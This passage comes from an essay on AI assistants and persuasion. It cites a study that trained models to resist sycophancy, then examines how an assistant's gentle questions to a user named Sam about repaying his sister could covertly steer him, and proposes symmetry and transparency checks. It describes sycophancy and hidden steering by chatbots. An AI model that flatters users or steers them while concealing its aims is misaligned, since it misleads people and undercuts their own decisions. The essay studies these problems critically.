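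A better aim is to make assistants ignore pressure while still responding to evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines these as separate goals and splits the training reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the context and factual accuracy. The method reduced sycophancy in all five models trained with it. On an outside test, models' tendency to follow a user's suggested answer fell by up to 17 percentage points, although the training hadn't included that kind of pressure. The study tested only models, and a quarrel between siblings has no known correct answer to train on.

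### When a gentle question is steering

A lecture at least shows Sam what the assistant thinks. A series of gentle questions could push Sam toward repaying the money as firmly as a lecture would, while appearing to leave the choice open. In the Hong Kong study of moral ratings, people apparently didn't notice that a chatbot was persuading them.

Some of the methods above do steer people. Frost and colleagues describe motivational interviewing as resolving people's mixed feelings "in favour of change". The breakup chatbot's instructions required it to identify at least one "limiting belief" before moving on, so it would keep looking even if a user's beliefs were reasonable. This is less troubling when people have come for that kind of help. A man who sees a counselor about his drinking knows what the counselor hopes will happen, and someone who opens a breakup app wants to get over the breakup,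 but Sam hasn't agreed to any such goal.

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, advise counselors to stay neutral about choices where it isn't their place to prefer an outcome. But an assistant can't always be neutral about the loan, because the sister has a claim on the money and Sam may have asked for the assistant's judgment.

One check is whether the assistant would ask a similar question if Sam leaned the other way. Suppose Sam wanted to repay all 4,000 dollars tonight and skip the rent. An assistant trying to help Sam think should then ask whether Sam's sister said there was no hurry. If it questions Sam only when Sam wants to delay, it is steering Sam toward repaying sooner.

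It also matters whether the assistant would explain why it is asking. "Did she say what the money was for?" is a trap if the assistant already knows and only wants Sam to admit it. It would be more honest to say, "I'm asking about the car because I think that's why she's upset." Sam might find this more annoying and less persuasive than a neutral-sounding question, but it lets Sam dispute the assistant's reason, which is hard to do when the assistant hides it.

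Even an honest assistant influences Sam by choosing which question to ask. Saying nothing also influences Sam, because it leaves Sam's original story unchallenged. An assistant can't avoid influencing people, but it can use facts they can check and give its opinion openly when asked.
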